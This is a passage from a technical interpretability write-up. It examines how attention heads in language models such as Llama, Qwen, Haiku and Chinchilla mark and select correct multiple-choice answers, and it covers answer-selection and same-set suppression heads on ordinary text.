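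Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar mark in two open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the right option from the residual stream at the line break after it. They then paired prompts whose right answers had different letters, and copied the component along the classifier's direction between options with the same letter, which in effect moves the mark from the right option to a wrong one.

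The logit of the wrong option's letter rose 75–87% of the way to its value in the prompt where that letter was correct in Llama, and 38–45% of the way in Qwen. Copying the component between options with the same *text*, which leaves the mark where it was, had no such effect. Wong and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of a component tied to the letter, but a mark that means only "correct" would produce the same result. They edited the residual stream, not the keys of particular heads, so the experiment does not show how attention uses the mark.

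A correct match does not guarantee a correct answer. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) scores options by the query-key products of "select-and-copy" heads, and these scores can identify the right option even when the model fails to give its letter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes, reports that competing negative feature pairs can instead draw these heads' attention away from the right option, even though it is still marked as correct.

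### How an option gets its mark

Kamath and colleagues also tried to trace where the "correct answer" features came from. The attribution graph linked them to features for 1945 as the end of World War II, active at the option, and to "end of World War 2" features in the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not tell how the model combined the question with the option. They explained how a head finds the right answer, but not how the model determines that it is right.

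They made more progress on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the color of a banana is yellow. Two sets of heads attend from the color back to "banana". Feature pairs that combine banana with yellow raise the attention scores of "concordance heads" and lower those of "discordance heads", while pairs that combine banana with red do the reverse. The two sets then write different features, which lead to "Yes" or "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the right color and then compares it with "yellow".

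Lowering a "yellow" feature and raising a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. Heads at "1945" could mark a multiple-choice option in a similar way, by checking whether the year fits the question, but the error nodes prevented the researchers from seeing whether this happens.

Marking the correct option cannot be the only way models answer multiple-choice questions. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a model can mark an option such as "1945" as correct only if it has already read the question. When the options come first, the model cannot mark the correct one as it reads it. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of school science questions correctly when the options came first, compared with 98.6% when the question did.

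The post also compares the heads that contribute most directly to the right letter in three Llama 3 models, each tested on a different set of questions. The heads were nearly identical for the two orders. The author concludes that these models mainly use something other than "correct answer" features, even when the question comes first.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker because, as the author acknowledges, two different mechanisms could feed into the same final heads. In Chinchilla, for example, the correct-letter heads would do the same job however the content gatherers found the right text. A model could look for a mark when the question comes before the options, and compare the question with each option when the question comes after them. Comparing the content gatherers' QK attributions for the two orders would test this.

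### The answer selection head on general text

Multiple-choice questions are a small part of ordinary text, so a model is unlikely to have a head that handles only them. Luger and colleagues examined one of the Haiku heads, which they call the answer selection head, on a broad sample of text. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question.

Attributions on some of these examples, including a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, each showed a key feature that marked some content as relevant and a query feature that indicated the model was about to produce content with that mark. The OV circuit then copied the content. Answering multiple-choice questions therefore seems to be one use of a broader behaviour, in which the head finds the earlier content that the model is about to mention and helps the model repeat it.

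The features were different in each kind of text. For example, the multiple-choice query feature is never active together with the sentiment key feature. The head could therefore have one general role or several separate roles that follow the same template.

Luger and colleagues first used principal component analysis to look for separate roles in the answer selection head. Its queries and keys formed one continuous cloud, whereas those of the head that joins the two tokens of a year had formed distinct clusters for its unrelated functions. This suggests that the answer selection head has a single role, but the analysis shows only the directions of greatest variation and could miss a division in other directions.

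### Different features, similar keys

They then tested whether the head treats different marks alike. For the "correct answer" feature $c$ and every other feature $n$, they computed the cosine similarity after the head's key projection:

$$\cos\left(W_K d_c,\; W_K d_n\right)$$

Features that are nearly at right angles in the residual stream can have very similar keys. For example, the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, but a projection that keeps only the first coordinate maps both to 1. A query that matches one therefore matches the other equally well.

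After the projection, the features closest to "correct answer" also marked relevant content, though many were unrelated to multiple choice. These features were nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The same was true on the query side. For the head that joins the tokens of a year, however, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

The nearest features' shared meaning is stronger evidence than their closeness, because some features would be this close by chance. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, and a head's key space has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Among 10 million random directions in 128 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would have a cosine similarity above 0.4. Chance would not explain why the nearest features all mark relevant content, but "relevant content" is a loose description that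 many features could fit.

The marks may also have similar keys only because they never occur together, as Wynroe and Sharkey's warning about raw coefficients implies. Researchers could test whether the head treats the marks as interchangeable by adding the sentiment mark to the keys at a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. If the head has one general role, it should attend more to that option.

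Luger and colleagues suspect that the head has a single role, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and their description of that role is too vague to predict where the head should attend in a new text. A more precise description would let them check every example in a large sample and find the ones that do not fit.

### Attending to what does not fit

Some heads attend to an item because it does not belong. Luger and colleagues found one head that mostly attends between names of places, people and teams. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In a sentence they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who did play for Real Madrid.

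These examples led to the test with 185 sentences, in which a country's name almost always attended most to the one foreign city in the list. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a mean cosine similarity of +0.17. The head's query and key projections create the suppression by making this similarity strongly negative.

The pattern was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. One passage about a trip to Zambia contains the words "we've had a real laugh" and later mentions Ivory Coast. From "Ivory", the head gave the "a" in that phrase an attention weight of 0.87, although "a" has nothing to do with countries.

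The reason was visible in the QK attributions, where the largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambia feature in the key at "a". Luger and colleagues then looked for a head that could have put the Zambia feature there, and found one that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambia features that the later head reads, which is K-composition, as in induction.

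If the head suppresses matches, replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia should reduce its attention to "a". The attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with Zambia and to 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The low values for Zambia and Lusaka support the explanation, but the median is also far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries does not by itself account for the strong attention from "Ivory". Removing the Zambia features from the key at "a" would test their role more directly.

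The large positive term for Ivory Coast and Zambia can be consistent with the near-zero similarity between a country's query and the keys of foreign cities, because Luger and colleagues measured that similarity after subtracting the averages, which removes any general attraction between places. Suppose every pair of places adds 3 to the score and a match between a country and its own places subtracts 4. A mismatched pair then contributes 3 and a matched pair −1, so the mismatch would appear as a positive term in an attribution, even though the head's only preference between places comes from suppressing matches.

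### What the attended word leaves out

The text of an attended token can be a poor guide to why a head attends to it. The "a" in the Zambia passage is an extreme example, and multiple-choice questions are a more ordinary one. Some of the Llama heads in the LessWrong post attend to the line break after the right option, the same kind of token at which Wong and colleagues could read whether an option was correct. The attention pattern shows only a line break, so we have to look at the features there to find out what distinguishes it from the other line breaks.

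Prompts written to isolate a behaviour can also make a head's role seem narrower than it is. When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text with same-set suppression in mind, they found that some of the head's examples did not involve places, and others connected places in the same region with no odd one out. They think same-set suppression is only part of what the head does, even with places.

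The correct-letter heads in Chinchilla may also have wider roles. Lieberum and colleagues tested them only on multiple-choice questions and report having no evidence about what the heads do in general text. The answer selection head had an equally specific label until Luger and colleagues examined it on other texts.
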